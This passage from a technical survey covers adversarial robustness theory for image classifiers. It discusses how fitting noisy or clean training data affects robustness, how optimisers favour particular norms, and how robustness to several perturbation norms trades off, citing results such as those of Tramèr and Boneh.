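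For example, suppose the data form 100 equally likely clusters, each of which fits into one ball, and 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that every test example is vulnerable. Smaller samples also do harm. About 10% of the clusters contain a wrong label with 1,000 examples, 63% with 10,000, and 99% with 50,000. More data makes an interpolating classifier less robust here because the number of wrong labels grows with the sample.

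Like the coverage argument for protecting new points, the theorem is limited in high dimensions because the number of balls $K$ can be exponential in $d$. CIFAR-10 test images typically lie much farther from the training images than the usual attack radius, so an attacker can almost never turn one into a mislabelled training image. If wrong labels harm robustness on CIFAR-10, it must be because networks extend those labels well beyond the mislabelled images.

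### What trained networks do with wrong labels

An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that networks extend wrong labels in this way. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels of either picture, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, a four-layer network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its ordinary and its robust test error stayed low. With a noise variance of 1, the network fitted every label. Over a range of flip rates, its ordinary test error stayed near zero while its error under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 64/255 rose sharply.

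Most successful attacks ended close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. But they did not reach the mislabelled pictures themselves, because the pixel noise was so strong that two copies of the same picture differ by far more than 64/255 in some pixel. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted both.

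Adversarial training can fit fewer wrong labels than ordinary training. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images, about 9,000, random labels. Ordinary training fitted all of them. Adversarial training at radius 0.3 left 997 training images misclassified, and 994 of these were among the relabelled ones. It still fitted most of the relabelled images, about 8,000.

Leaving correctly labelled examples unfitted can reduce test accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks also misclassified unusual but correctly labelled training images, and then misclassified test images that resembled them. They suggest that this partly explains why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. They also note that memorised noise explains only part of networks' vulnerability.

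### Exact fitting when all labels are correct

Fitting every training point exactly can harm robustness even when all the labels are correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows this with linear regression, where the task is to predict a number. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal values, and the correct answer is $\theta^*\cdot x$ for an unknown vector $\theta^*$ of length 1. When there are fewer than $d$ training examples, many weight vectors fit them exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the average squared error, which keeps the weights smaller and the fit inexact.

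The attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2\le r$ and $\theta^*\cdot\delta=0$, so the correct answer never changes. Such an attack exploits only $\theta_\perp$, the part of the weight vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. It increases the prediction error at $x$ by $r\|\theta_\perp\|_2$, which makes the robust risk

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\big(|(\theta-\theta^*)\cdot x|+r\|\theta_\perp\|_2\big)^2\Big].$$

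Donhauser and colleagues derive the limit of this risk as $d$ and $N$ grow in a fixed proportion. With four input values per training example and $r=0.4$, their formula gives:

| Predictor | Weight along $\theta^*$ (ideal: 1) | Squared length of $\theta_\perp$ (ideal: 0) | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=3.5$ | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
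| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ridge penalty halves the useful part of the weights but removes almost three quarters of the squared length that the attacker can exploit. It therefore improves predictions under attack at the expense of ordinary ones. Setting $\lambda=3.5$ is close to the best choice and lowers the robust risk by about 6%. This reduction is modest, but the exact fit does worse under attack than a predictor that ignores its input.

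Donhauser and colleagues also study adversarially trained linear classifiers under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The label is the sign of the first input value, and the other $d-1$ values are irrelevant. If training continues indefinitely, the weights approach the robust maximum-margin solution, which maximises the smallest attacked score in the training set among weights of a given $\ell_2$ length. Using a ridge penalty or early stopping instead gives lower robust test error.

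Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the maximum-margin solution does worse because the true rule's smallest margin is tiny. Among 1,000 examples, the first input value, which sets this margin, averages 0.8 in size, but the smallest is only about 0.001. Training can raise the scores of such borderline examples only by putting weight on irrelevant inputs. High-dimensional examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so each needs its own pattern of irrelevant weights. An attack lowers every score by $r$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of these weights. Regularised training favours a large average margin, which the true rule has. Their simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 input values support this explanation.

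Surprisingly, flipping a moderate share of the training labels in their simulations also made the unregularised classifier more robust. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier could fit all the attacked examples, so training could not reach the maximum-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

Small neural networks behaved similarly on images. To filter out wrong or ambiguous labels, Donhauser and colleagues took MNIST pictures of 1s and 3s and removed every image that took at least one of three networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Networks trained on 2,000 of the remaining images were still more robust when training stopped early than when it ran to the end. Wrong or ambiguous labels are therefore unlikely to be the only cause of robust overfitting.

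Avoiding an exact fit does not ensure robustness either. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an example in which one input direction determines the label and has variance 100, while 50,000 other directions have variance 1. The best linear combination of the training examples starts to predict well with about five examples, whereas the exact fit needs about 500. This best combination misses the training labels by a wide margin, but it can still be easy to attack because it keeps some weight on the irrelevant directions. That weight has little effect on a random test input, but an attacker can target it. Removing this sensitivity takes more examples than reaching low ordinary error does.

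### Very wide networks and noisy data

The effect is larger when the training answers contain noise. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) analyses ReLU networks so wide that their weights barely move during training. In this limit, training amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The training answers are $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$, where $f^*$ is an unknown smooth function and $\xi_i$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The inputs are spread over the whole unit cube, and the dimension $d$ stays fixed as $N$ grows. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared difference between the correct answer $f^*(x)$ and the network's output at any point within distance $r$ of $x$.

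If training stops at a suitable time, the adversarial risk is at most of order

$$N^{-\frac{2\kappa}{2\kappa+d}}+r^{2\min(1,\kappa)},$$

where $\kappa>d/2$ measures the smoothness of $f^*$. The first term is the cost of learning from a finite sample. The second remains even with unlimited data, because the correct answers themselves vary within a ball. Hou and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better order for all functions of this smoothness, which makes early stopping minimax optimal.

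If training continues until the network fits every answer, it reaches the smoothest exact fit as measured by the kernel, known as the minimum-norm interpolant. Its adversarial risk is at least a constant times

$$\ln(Nr^d)$$

once $N$ is large, provided that $Nr^d$ grows without limit. The reason is similar to that for mislabelled examples. A ball of radius $r$ contains on the order of $Nr^d$ training points, and at each of them the network outputs the correct value plus noise. The attacker can pick the point with the largest noise. Among 100 normal values the largest averages $2.5\sigma$, and among 10,000 it averages $3.9\sigma$. The adversarial risk therefore diverges, but very slowly.

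This argument uses only the exact fit, so it applies to other interpolating methods too. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, had already shown that interpolation harms robustness for a related class of smooth functions, although some interpolating methods achieve the best possible ordinary risk. Hou and colleagues give an example with a modified kernel that has a very narrow peak. As $N$ grows, the ordinary error of its exact fit goes to zero for smooth functions, while its adversarial risk diverges. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found that fitting noise can make adversarial risk grow very large even when the true function is robust.

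In experiments by Hou and colleagues, adversarial risk first fell and then rose as training continued. The rise was steep on noisy samples of a sine curve. A network with 100,000 hidden units trained on ten such points developed sharp peaks at the noisy ones, which gave it a large Lipschitz constant. In five dimensions, and on a medical data set with ten variables, the risk rose and then levelled off. The theorem does not explain the rise in the five-dimensional case, because with 400 training points in the cube, a ball of radius 0.05 contains an average of 0.0007 training points.

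### A transformer that fits the data and stays robust

Exact fitting can also be harmless under attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each patch. Their network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

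The data follow a version of Li and Li's patch model, with a few patches of $d$ values each. The signal has length $\alpha$ and a direction that depends on the class, and the other patches contain normal noise of size $\sigma$ in nearly every direction. All labels are correct. The attacker can move every patch by up to $r$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the signal's length with that of a noise patch:

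$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $N^2$, with further factors that depend on the network and the target loss. It covers two ranges of the attack radius:

- If $r$ is at most of order $\alpha/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, it is enough for $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to exceed a constant. Attention then learns to focus on the signal.
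- If $r$ is larger but still at most of order $\alpha$, then $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be at least of order $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the target training loss. The attack prevents attention from learning, so the network weights all patches almost equally and behaves like a linear classifier.

In both ranges, adversarial training reduces the robust training loss to $\epsilon$, and the robust test error is at most

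$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\alpha-r)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The numerator is the square of the signal length that remains after an attack directly against it. If the bound without an attack is $e^{-20}$, or two in a billion, then an attack of half the signal's length raises it to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. At 80% of the signal's length it is 45%. The guarantee fades as $r$ approaches $\alpha$, the range in which Li and Li proved that adversarial training of a different network memorises noise and fails on new data.

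The signal can be much weaker than the noise if there are enough examples. With $N=1{,}000$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, a noise patch has length 1,000, but a signal of length 32 satisfies the first condition if the constant in that condition is one. Neither this theorem nor Lee and Chung's covers CIFAR-10, whose images have far fewer than $N^2$ values.

### Why the conclusions differ

The results for exact fitting rest on different assumptions:

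| Result | Training labels | Data | Exact fitting under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Some wrong | Wrong labels lie within reach of most test points | Every exact fit fails |
| Hou and colleagues | Noisy numbers | Fixed dimension, many training points per ball | Risk grows without limit |
| Donhauser and colleagues | All correct | Dimension proportional to sample size, signal no stronger than any other input | Worse than a regularised fit |
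| Zhang and colleagues | All correct | Dimension at least of order $N^2$, strong signal in every example | Low robust error after adversarial training |

When training points with wrong or noisy labels lie within the attacker's reach of most test points, no choice of architecture or training method can make an exact fit robust. The transformer theorem avoids this problem because its labels are correct. The linear and transformer results without wrong labels differ because of their data. In the linear models, many examples lie close to the true boundary, and fitting them requires putting weight on irrelevant inputs. In the transformer model, every example contains the signal at full strength, so no example is borderline. The high dimension also keeps the noise in different examples nearly at right angles, so what the network memorises about one example has little effect on another.

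Some label noise may be harmless in such favourable conditions. Hao and Zhang cite a 2023 proof that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit benignly when the noise level is low.

### A large margin in the weights is not a large margin in the inputs

Some data sets allow both robust and fragile exact fits, and ordinary training prefers a fragile one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained without attacks. They rely on earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky on gradient flow with a logistic or exponential loss. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights $\theta$ grow without limit, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

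$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\text{ for every }i.$$

The aim in this problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. This is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and making the lowest score as large as possible. That lowest score is called the margin in parameter space. For a linear classifier without a bias, dividing the score by the length of the weights gives the distance to the boundary, so a large margin in parameter space is also a large margin in input space. For a ReLU network, increasing one margin can reduce the other.

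Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with $d$ training points $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the points have label +1 and half have label −1. Two networks with one hidden unit per point give every example a score of exactly 1 in favour of its label:

$$f_{\text{robust}}(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma\Big(\frac{2}{d}x_j\cdot x-1\Big),\qquad f_{\text{fragile}}(x)=\sum_j y_j\,\sigma\Big(\frac1d x_j\cdot x\Big).$$

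Here $\sigma$ is again the ReLU operation. In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps every unit except the example's own switched off, and another unit starts to respond only after the input has moved by $\sqrt d/2$. In the fragile network, the other units are exactly at their threshold and respond to any movement in their direction. Starting from an example labelled +1, an attacker can move a little towards all $d/2$ examples labelled −1 at once:

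$$z=\frac4d\sum_{j:\,y_j=-1}x_j.$$

Each of the $d/2$ units for the class −1 then outputs $4/d$, which subtracts 2 from the score and changes it from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length $2\sqrt2$ in every dimension. For $d=10{,}000$, the two networks compare as follows:

| Network | Squared length of all weights and biases | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 20,004 | At least 50 needed to change a label |
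| Fragile | 10,001 | 2.83 is enough |

The points are 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand perturbations larger than about 71 around all of them. The robust network withstands perturbations up to about 70% of this limit, and the fragile one at most 4%. But the fragile network has smaller weights, and therefore a larger margin in parameter space.

The general theorem covers training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to one another, with a fixed share in each class. For points in random directions, the number of examples $N$ can be about $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. Every network that satisfies the optimality conditions changes its answer on every training example under a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, although a network exists that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The result holds for networks of any width. Because the perturbed points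 are the training points themselves, ordinary training in this setting fails even at robust memorisation.

Vardi and colleagues tested larger samples than the theorem covers, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points. At least 92% of the examples ended up with scores within 10% of the smallest score. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$, added or subtracted according to the label, changed the network's answer on all of these examples. With as many examples as input values, changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect on the perturbation's size.

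Frei and colleagues extend the theorem to new data in the model with $m$ clusters described earlier. The perturbation that fools the trained networks is a multiple of

$$\sum_{j=1}^m y_jc_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ its label. It depends only on the distribution, so the same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow might reach, on almost every test example. This matches the observation that adversarial perturbations often work on many images and transfer between networks. When each cluster is tightly concentrated around its centre, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same examples withstands much larger perturbations, of order $\sqrt d$. It also fits every training label exactly, so the fragility comes from the exact fit that gradient flow selects.

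## How does the choice of norm change the result?

Gradient flow selects among exact fits by the size of their weights, whereas the attacker is limited by the size of the change to the input. Each size is measured in some norm. If the two norms are poorly matched, training can fit every ball around the training points and still produce weights that an attacker can exploit on new points. The relation between the norms is exact for linear classifiers, whose margins have a simple formula.

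### The margin of a linear classifier

A perturbation $\delta$ changes a linear classifier's score $w\cdot x$ by $w\cdot\delta$. The largest change that a perturbation of $\ell_p$ norm 1 can cause is the dual norm of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le1}w\cdot\delta=\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

In the sample-size results, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can move a linear classifier's output by up to its budget times $\|w\|_1$, and an $\ell_2$ attack by up to its budget times $\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_1$ attacker does best by spending the whole budget on the input value with the largest absolute weight, so the multiplier is $\|w\|_\infty$.

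A perturbation of size $t$ therefore changes the score by at most $t\|w\|_q$. It can reverse the label only when this amount reaches $|w\cdot x|$, so the margin at $x$ is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Suppose class +1 has a single example $x$ with 101 input values. The first value is 1 and the other hundred are 0.2. The only example of class −1 is $-x$. Four sets of weights all classify both examples correctly, but their margins differ:

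| Weights | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin | $\ell_1$ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the strong value, 0 on the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 on the strong value, 1 on each weak value | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Proportional to the values: 1 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 1 on every value | 0.21 | 2.09 | 21 |

The first two rows rank in opposite orders of robustness under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. The classifier that uses the hundred weak values has a score of 20. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can bring that score to zero by lowering all hundred values by 0.2. The same change has an $\ell_2$ norm of $0.2\sqrt{100}=2$, so under $\ell_2$ this classifier is twice as robust as the one that uses the strong value.

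The highest margin in each column is half the distance between $x$ and $-x$ in that norm, which is the largest margin any classifier can have. A different classifier reaches this maximum in each norm.

### What the conversion between norms means for an image

Any perturbation with $d$ values satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

For a change $\delta$ to an image with $d$ values, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$. The first two quantities are equal when only one value changes, and the last two are equal when all values change by the same amount. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.4, so the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 just fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74. That $\ell_2$ ball also contains the image with one black pixel turned white, a change of size $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Each of that pixel's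 three colour values changes by 255 levels, about 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 levels.

A robustness guarantee loses strength when it is converted from one norm to another. A classifier that withstands every $\ell_2$ perturbation of size 0.5 is guaranteed to withstand $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $0.5/\sqrt d = 0.5/55.4\approx0.009$, or just over 2/255. In the other direction, withstanding every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size 8/255 guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of only 0.031. The same factor $\sqrt d$ restricted the general network-size bounds to small $\ell_\infty$ ratios.

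The coverage argument holds in every norm, but the norm determines how large the training margins are, how far new points lie from the training points, and which exact fit has the largest margin.

### Training methods favour particular norms

Steepest descent is a family of training methods, each defined by a norm on the weights. At every step, the method considers all weight changes of a given size in its norm and makes the one that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent is the $\ell_2$ member of the family. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, work out what three of these methods imply for robustness:

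| Method | What a step changes | Norm of the weights it minimises | Margin it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | Only the weight with the largest gradient | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
| Gradient descent | Every weight, in proportion to its gradient | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ |
| Sign descent | Every weight, by the same amount | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ |

Their argument joins two earlier results. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent on linearly separable data, with an exponential loss, approaches the direction of the weights that are smallest in the method's own norm while giving every example a score of at least 1. Ben-Tal and colleagues showed that the weights with the smallest dual norm have the largest margin. Training a linear classifier without any attacks therefore reaches the greatest possible robustness around the training points in one particular norm.

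In the two-example problem, the gradient is always proportional to $x$. Starting from zero, gradient descent produces weights of 1 and 0.2, up to scale. Sign descent makes all the weights equal, and coordinate descent changes only the weight of the strong value. These three classifiers have the highest margins in $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ respectively.

In simulations, Faghri and colleagues found that the difference between the methods grew with the number of input values per training example. They also found that the architecture matters. Gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network minimises the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights' Fourier coefficients, which describe the weights as a sum of waves. This makes the classifier as robust as possible to perturbations whose strength is limited at every frequency. When the researchers attacked leading CIFAR-10 defences with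 this kind of perturbation, those of size 20/255 removed nearly all of the defences' accuracy and were still hard to see.

Their theorems concern margins at the training points, and do not say how the classifier will do on new ones.

### Adversarial training mixes two norms

Adversarial training brings the attacker's norm into the choice of weights. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, analyse linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on attacked examples. If the attack has radius $r$ in the $\ell_p$ norm and some linear classifier can withstand it, the direction of the weights approaches the solution of

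$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i\ge1\text{ for every }i.$$

The first norm comes from gradient descent and the second from the attack. The number $\lambda$ depends on the data and grows with $r$. The solution has an $\ell_p$ margin of at least $r$ on every training example, and this margin approaches the largest possible value as $r$ nears its limit.

In the two-example problem, adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks subtracts $r$ from each value before setting the weights, and drops any value that would become negative. At $r=0.1$ the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the $\ell_\infty$ margin is 0.27, barely above the 0.24 of ordinary gradient descent. At $r=0.2$ the weak values drop out and the margin rises to 1. Training with a small radius can therefore miss most of the achievable robustness.

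With $\ell_2$ attacks, both terms are the same norm, so adversarial training approaches the same classifier as ordinary gradient descent, but much faster. Li, Fang and colleagues prove that with a radius close to the largest $\ell_2$ margin, the error in direction after $T$ steps is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides $1/\sqrt T$ by about 32 but $1/\log T$ by only 2.

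### Two robust fits with different test errors

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extend this result to the whole steepest descent family and ask what it means for new data. They consider the idealised version with infinitely small steps. If the method uses the $\ell_a$ norm, the direction of the weights solves

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w\cdot x_i-r\|w\|_q\ge1\text{ for every }i.$$

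The constraint requires a correct answer at every point in the ball around each training example. Every method in the family satisfies it, so all of them reach zero robust training error. They select different fits from the many robust ones, so their robust test errors can differ.

To see which choice suits $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust test error of the fits with the smallest $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms. Let $w^*$ be a rule that gives every attacked example a score of at least 1 in favour of its label. Apart from constants and a term for the confidence level, the bounds are

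$$\frac{\|w^*\|_1}{\sqrt N}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}+r\Big)\quad\text{for }\ell_1,\qquad
\frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt N}\Big(\max_i\|x_i\|_2+r\sqrt d\Big)\quad\text{for }\ell_2.$$

The $\ell_2$ bound contains the dimension factor known from the sample-size results, but $\|w^*\|_2$ may be much smaller than $\|w^*\|_1$, which can make up for it. The better choice therefore depends on how many entries of the rule and the inputs are non-zero. Suppose both have four entries of size about 1 among 512. The attack adds $4r$ to the expression for $\ell_1$ and $45r$ to the one for $\ell_2$, before division by $\sqrt N$. If all 512 entries of the rule are of size 1, the attack adds $512r$ to both. The four combinations give these predictions:

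| Rule | Inputs | Without an attack | Under a stronger $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero entries | Few non-zero entries | Similar | $\ell_1$ better |
| Few non-zero entries | Many non-zero entries | $\ell_1$ better | $\ell_1$ better |
| Many non-zero entries | Few non-zero entries | $\ell_2$ better | $\ell_2$ better |
| Many non-zero entries | Many non-zero entries | Similar | Similar |

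Choosing the dual of the attacker's norm is therefore good advice for many problems but not all. These are upper bounds, so they suggest which method will do better but don't prove it.

Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent with gradient descent in simulations with 512 input values. They set the attack radius to a quarter of the largest that any linear classifier could withstand on the training set. When both the rule and the inputs had many non-zero entries, the two methods generalised about equally well after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the robust generalisation gap was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent, although both methods had fitted the training balls completely. The bounds had predicted little difference in this case, so they understate the optimiser's effect.

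The advantage does not keep growing with the radius. At the largest radius that the training set allows, every classifier that fits the balls has the maximum margin in every norm, so the choice of method no longer matters. On unperturbed inputs, coordinate descent generalised worse than gradient descent in the case with many non-zero entries, at half the largest radius.

### The same functions with different parameters

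Changing the network can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network computes $w\cdot x$ but stores each weight as a difference of two squares:

$$w_j=u_j^2-v_j^2.$$

This model can represent exactly the same classifiers as an ordinary linear model, but gradient descent now keeps the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters $u$ and $v$ small. Each weight $w_j$ adds at least $|w_j|$ to that squared norm. For example, a weight of 9 adds 9 when stored as $u_j=3$ and $v_j=0$, whereas it adds 81 in a linear model that stores the weight directly. The smallest possible total is $\|w\|_1$, so minimising the $\ell_2$ norm of the parameters amounts to minimising the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights.

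Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the two minimisation problems have the same optimal value. For training itself, they prove only that gradient flow approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for a minimum. In their simulations, gradient descent on the diagonal network, like coordinate descent, did better than gradient descent on the linear model.

### Does this carry over to deep networks?

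For networks that are not linear in their inputs, the margin has no such formula, and nobody knows in general which norm an optimiser favours. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore tested whether the choice of optimiser matters. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 2 and 7 apart, using small random subsets of MNIST. In ordinary training, gradient descent and sign descent gave similar test accuracy. In adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's accuracy on attacked test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. Robust test error also rose late in training under gradient descent but not under sign descent.

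This supports the claim that two robust fits can differ on new data, but the optimiser that did better is not the one the linear theory would suggest. In a linear model, sign descent maximises the $\ell_1$ margin, so it is poorly suited to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With convolutional networks the order was reversed, and gradient descent generalised better. That gap grew as the researchers raised the attack radius or used fewer training images. So the choice of optimiser matters more in harder robust problems, but its effect depends on the architecture in ways that theory cannot yet predict.

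These experiments were small, and with only three runs per setting, chance could have affected the results. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) examines the question at a larger scale, using three optimisers for adversarial training against several norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One of the optimisers, Muon, approximates steepest descent in a norm that measures how far each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

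### Robustness in one norm can exclude robustness in another

Could a classifier simply be robust in every norm? In the two-example problem, the strong value withstands $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to 1, and the hundred weak values withstand $\ell_1$ perturbations up to 20. But no classifier can withstand both an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.4 and an $\ell_1$ attack of size 2:

- Starting from $x$, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers every weak value by 0.4. The result is a 1 followed by a hundred values of −0.2.
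- Starting from $-x$, the $\ell_1$ attacker raises the first value from −1 to 1. The result is again a 1 followed by a hundred values of −0.2.

The two examples have different labels, so any answer at this point is wrong for one of them. Both radii are far below half the separation in their own norms, which is 1 for $\ell_\infty$ and 21 for $\ell_1$. An $\ell_\infty$ ball and an $\ell_1$ ball can therefore overlap even when the robustness ratio is safe in each norm separately.

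Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove the corresponding theorem for noisy data. The strong value equals the label with some fixed probability, and each of $d$ weak values is normal with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the label, where $\eta$ is a constant divided by $\sqrt d$. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $2\eta$ and an $\ell_1$ radius of 2, every classifier's two robust errors average at least one half, so no classifier does better than one that ignores its input. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real data are more complicated, and that such constructions need not mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

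### Training on several balls at once

Tramèr and Boneh then trained networks against several attacks. For each training image, they either used the most damaging of the attacks or averaged the loss over all of them. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ radius of 7.84, they measured how many test images the networks classified correctly under both attacks:

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy when the attacker may choose either norm |
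|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 53.1% |
| Both, averaged | 59.4% |
| Both, the more damaging one | 61.1% |

The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 71.0% accuracy against them, but it lost almost all of its robustness when the attacker could switch norms. That was the best accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and the best against $\ell_1$ attacks alone was 66.2%. Without any trade-off, one network could have reached 66.2% against both, about five points more than the best result against both.

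Both networks trained against two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so a lack of capacity to fit that set would not explain the loss in test accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that adding a norm widens the robust generalisation gap, and suggest that the networks memorise more because they cannot learn features that are robust in both norms.

On MNIST, training against gradient-based attacks produced a low robust training error without real robustness. The networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This defeats $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because most pixels are black and the attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels above it, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, which gives gradient-based attacks no signal to change that pixel. Attacks that do not use gradients cut accuracy to about 50% when the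 attacker could choose among $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$.

Some combinations of norms come free. If a linear classifier withstands $\ell_1$ perturbations of size $r_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $r_\infty$, its score is at least $r_1\|w\|_\infty$ and at least $r_\infty\|w\|_1$. Since $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, its $\ell_2$ margin is at least

$$\sqrt{r_1r_\infty}.$$

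With $r_1=12$ and $r_\infty=8/255$, the two guarantees together give an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.61, whereas converting each separately gives only 0.22 and 0.03. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) cites a proof by Croce and Hein that extends certificates for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ to every $\ell_p$ norm. It also describes a method that uses this result by fine-tuning a network on only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

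The benefit does not extend to every kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of the two, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. For $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise, combining the attacks lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

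### Recent work on several norms and unforeseen changes

Later methods search the combined set more directly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced an attack that computes a step in each norm and takes the most damaging one, so it can switch norms as it proceeds. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing multi-norm method. It reports the best accuracy so far for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack may use $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, with radii of either (12, 0.5, 2/255) or (12, 1.5, 8/255) respectively. A network's accuracy against all three attacks together cannot exceed its accuracy against the hardest one.

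Such training covers only the perturbation sets the designer has listed. Adversarial purification instead processes an input to remove a possible perturbation before it reaches the classifier. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) finds that purification carries over well to norms its designers did not anticipate, whereas adversarial training mainly protects against the attacks used in training. Adversarial training does better than purification when the norm stays the same and only the attack algorithm changes.

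Tests now cover more kinds of input too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) evaluates networks on 23, including the original images, AutoAttack's four attacks in each of three norms, and common corruptions. But it notes that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in the data.

### Is a norm ball the right set?

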